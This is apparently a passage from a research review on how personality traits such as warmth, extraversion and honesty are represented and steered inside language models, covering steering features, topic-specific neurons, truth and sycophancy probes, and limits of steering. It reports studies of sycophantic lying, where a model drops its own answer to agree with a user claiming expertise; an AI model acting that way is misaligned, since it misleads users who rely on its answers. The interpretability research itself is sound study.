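| Agreeableness | 157 | 160 | 62.8% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 316 | 329 | 82.9% | 87.0% | 90.4% |
| Extraversion | 319 | 298 | 39.7% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| Neuroticism | 274 | 151 | 10.2% | 21.2% | 44.1% |
| Openness | 132 | 95 | 51.6% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

The features for agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion barely changed after rewording. The gap for neuroticism shrank by 45%, so that feature probably responded partly to wording. All five features moved the model's choices in the right direction, but the one for openness had very little effect.

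These percentages are averages over all the situations in the benchmark. Strengthening the extraversion feature raised the score by about 21 points, which could mean a moderate effect in most situations or a large effect in a few. The averages therefore show that a trait feature has an effect beyond the sentences used to find it, but not that it has an effect in every situation.

On a second benchmark, SocialEval, the effect of strengthening a feature depended on the task. Strengthening extraversion improved the model's performance on tasks that needed expressive skill or taking another person's perspective, but worsened it on tasks that needed managing details. Strengthening neuroticism weakened rule-following but improved creative skill and the capacity for social warmth. Zhang, Wang and Su say that these benefits and drawbacks match findings about people. With five traits and many abilities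 to compare, however, some matches would occur by chance, and the link between neuroticism and warmth is not an obvious one in people. Still, an operator who strengthened one feature in all its products should expect it to improve performance on some tasks and worsen it on others.

### Steering by situation

If a trait's effect depends on the situation, steering might work better when it is adjusted to the situation. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, tried this with neurons, the single units inside a model's layers. They sorted questions into 30 topics, such as family, music and philosophy. For each trait and topic, they found the neurons whose rate of activity differed by more than 10 percentage points between prompts for the high and low ends of the trait.

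In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the neurons involved in a trait differed between topics, and similar topics tended to involve similar neurons. The two most dissimilar topics within a trait differed about as much as two different traits did. This is weak evidence for separate habits, because those two topics were the most extreme of the 435 possible pairs among 30 topics.

Questions on the same topic also produced similar activity and formed distinct clusters. Some of this similarity is expected, because replies about music share a vocabulary whatever the speaker's personality. The statistical method behind the clusters is also designed to separate topics as much as possible, using the researchers' own labels. It's therefore unclear how much of the similarity comes from the trait and how much from the topic.

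Wei and colleagues used these neurons in a steering method called IRIS. IRIS compares the activity each new question produces with the stored pattern for every topic. The closer the match, the more it strengthens that topic's neurons. The table compares IRIS with three alternatives in Llama-3-8B. Scores are out of 10 and measure how strongly the replies show the requested traits.

| Method | PersonalityBench | SPBench |
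|---|---|---|
| One fixed direction | 8.20 | 7.39 |
| A fixed set of neurons | 9.43 | 9.09 |
| Neurons weighted by situation (IRIS) | 9.59 | 9.26 |
| A detailed persona prompt | 9.43 | 9.10 |

IRIS beat the fixed direction by 1.4 points on PersonalityBench and 1.9 on SPBench. A fixed set of neurons achieved 1.2 and 1.7 points of those gains, so taking the situation into account added only about 0.2 points on each benchmark, though it also made the scores less variable. For agreeableness, the trait closest to warmth, IRIS scored lower than the fixed set on PersonalityBench (9.36 vs. 9.64) and higher on SPBench (9.09 vs. 8.82).

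The gain may be small because scores were already close to the maximum. The formula for weighting topics also barely distinguishes between them. As printed, it gives a topic with a similarity of 0.8 only 1.65 times the weight of one with a similarity of 0.3. A method that relied more heavily on the closest topics would better test whether a trait needs different handling in different situations.

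### A shared trait or separate habits

Work on honesty suggests that a model can represent a trait in both general and situation-specific ways. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activity) to tell true statements from false ones in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, also worked on facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But it scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

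That failure doesn't prove that the model represents sycophantic lying separately, because a probe can fail to transfer even when a general direction exists. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of truth and lying together, it did well on every kind, so the narrower probes had missed a general direction. After removing the general directions from the activity, the researchers still found others that worked in one domain and hardly at all elsewhere. A probe that transfers well therefore doesn't rule out local representations in the same model.

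Assistant training seems to divide a model's representation of truth further. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before assistant training and 0.62 afterwards. A developer might therefore widen a difference between contexts that the original model already had.

Sycophancy shows a similar mixture. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained sycophancy probes in Llama-3.2-3B on five sets of conversations. The sets fell into two groups, and probes transferred well within a group but poorly between groups. The researchers then described each reply by its position among personas such as a yes-man, a flatterer, a critic and a sceptic. Probes that used only these positions transferred better between the groups. The two kinds of sycophancy therefore share something related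 to character, although the test sets had only 22 to 40 examples each.

Finding different directions in different contexts doesn't settle whether a trait is stable either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared vectors for the same trait made by two different methods. In one case, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.54), yet steering with them produced nearly the same behaviour. Two weak vectors would also give similar results, so this is convincing only where each vector clearly changes what the model writes. Still, researchers should compare the effects of vectors as well as their directions, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did.

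On balance, the evidence suggests that models have shared traits whose expression depends on the situation, rather than collections of unrelated habits. The evil vectors worked across kinds of text, and the features Zhang, Wang and Su found worked in situations that were not used to find them. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) hypothesises that a model's personas largely share the same machinery and that persona vectors only adjust how it operates, which would explain these results. The work on truthfulness shows that local representations also exist. Nobody has measured how much of a trait such as warmth is shared between jobs such as customer service and medical advice.

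### Why reading a trait is easier than controlling it

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B's portrayals of 406 fictional characters to find directions in its internal activity that correspond to the Big Five traits. The directions worked well for detecting personality and cleanly separated adjectives associated with the high and low ends of each trait. Steering the model along the extraversion direction also changed which statements it chose to describe itself, but the same steering had no effect when the prompt included a description of a character. Steering also seemed to change the model's answers to open questions very little, including one about speaking to a dissatisfied customer, although the researchers judged this only by reading the replies.

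The general truth direction had the same limitation. It distinguished truth from falsehood in every domain, but steering Llama along it made the model slightly less confident in correct answers, while steering along directions specific to one domain made it more confident. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that adding a warmth direction changed a model's tone but did not consistently produce the commitments to help others that count as agreeable behaviour.

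A thermometer can show the temperature in every room of a house, but holding a match to it won't warm any of them. In the same way, a number inside a model may rise whenever a reply is warm without being what makes the reply warm. Suppose that the tendency to reply warmly in context $c$ is

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h$$

where $w_c$ describes how the later layers use the activity $h$ in that context. Steering by $\alpha v$ then changes the tendency by $\alpha\,(w_c \cdot v)$. A researcher can read warmth along $v$ wherever warm and cold replies differ in that direction. Steering works only where the later layers also use that direction to produce the reply.

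For example, suppose that two numbers both rise when a reply is warm. In customer service, the later layers use only the first number, and in medical advice only the second. A direction made from the first number alone would give good readings in both jobs:

| | Customer service | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Can the direction read warmth? | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of adding $\alpha$ to the first number | Warmth rises by $\alpha$ | None |

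Steering can also fail because a model already shows the trait as strongly as the test can measure. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, made steering vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Before steering, both models were already highly empathetic when users raised mental-health problems. Both also scored high on nine traits of agents, such as resourcefulness, and steering raised those scores by an average of only 3.8 and 2.4 points out of 100. For general traits such as sarcasm, the average increases were 21.4 and 11.3 points. When a trait is already near its maximum, researchers have to subtract the vector and see whether the trait weakens to find out whether the vector influences it.

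An operator with access to a model's internal activity could test warmth the way Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested evil. The operator would make one warmth vector from customer-service replies and another from medical replies, then test whether each vector can measure and change warmth in both jobs. If the customer-service vector measures warmth in medical replies but doesn't change it, the operator can use that vector to monitor the medical product but will need another way to make the product warmer.
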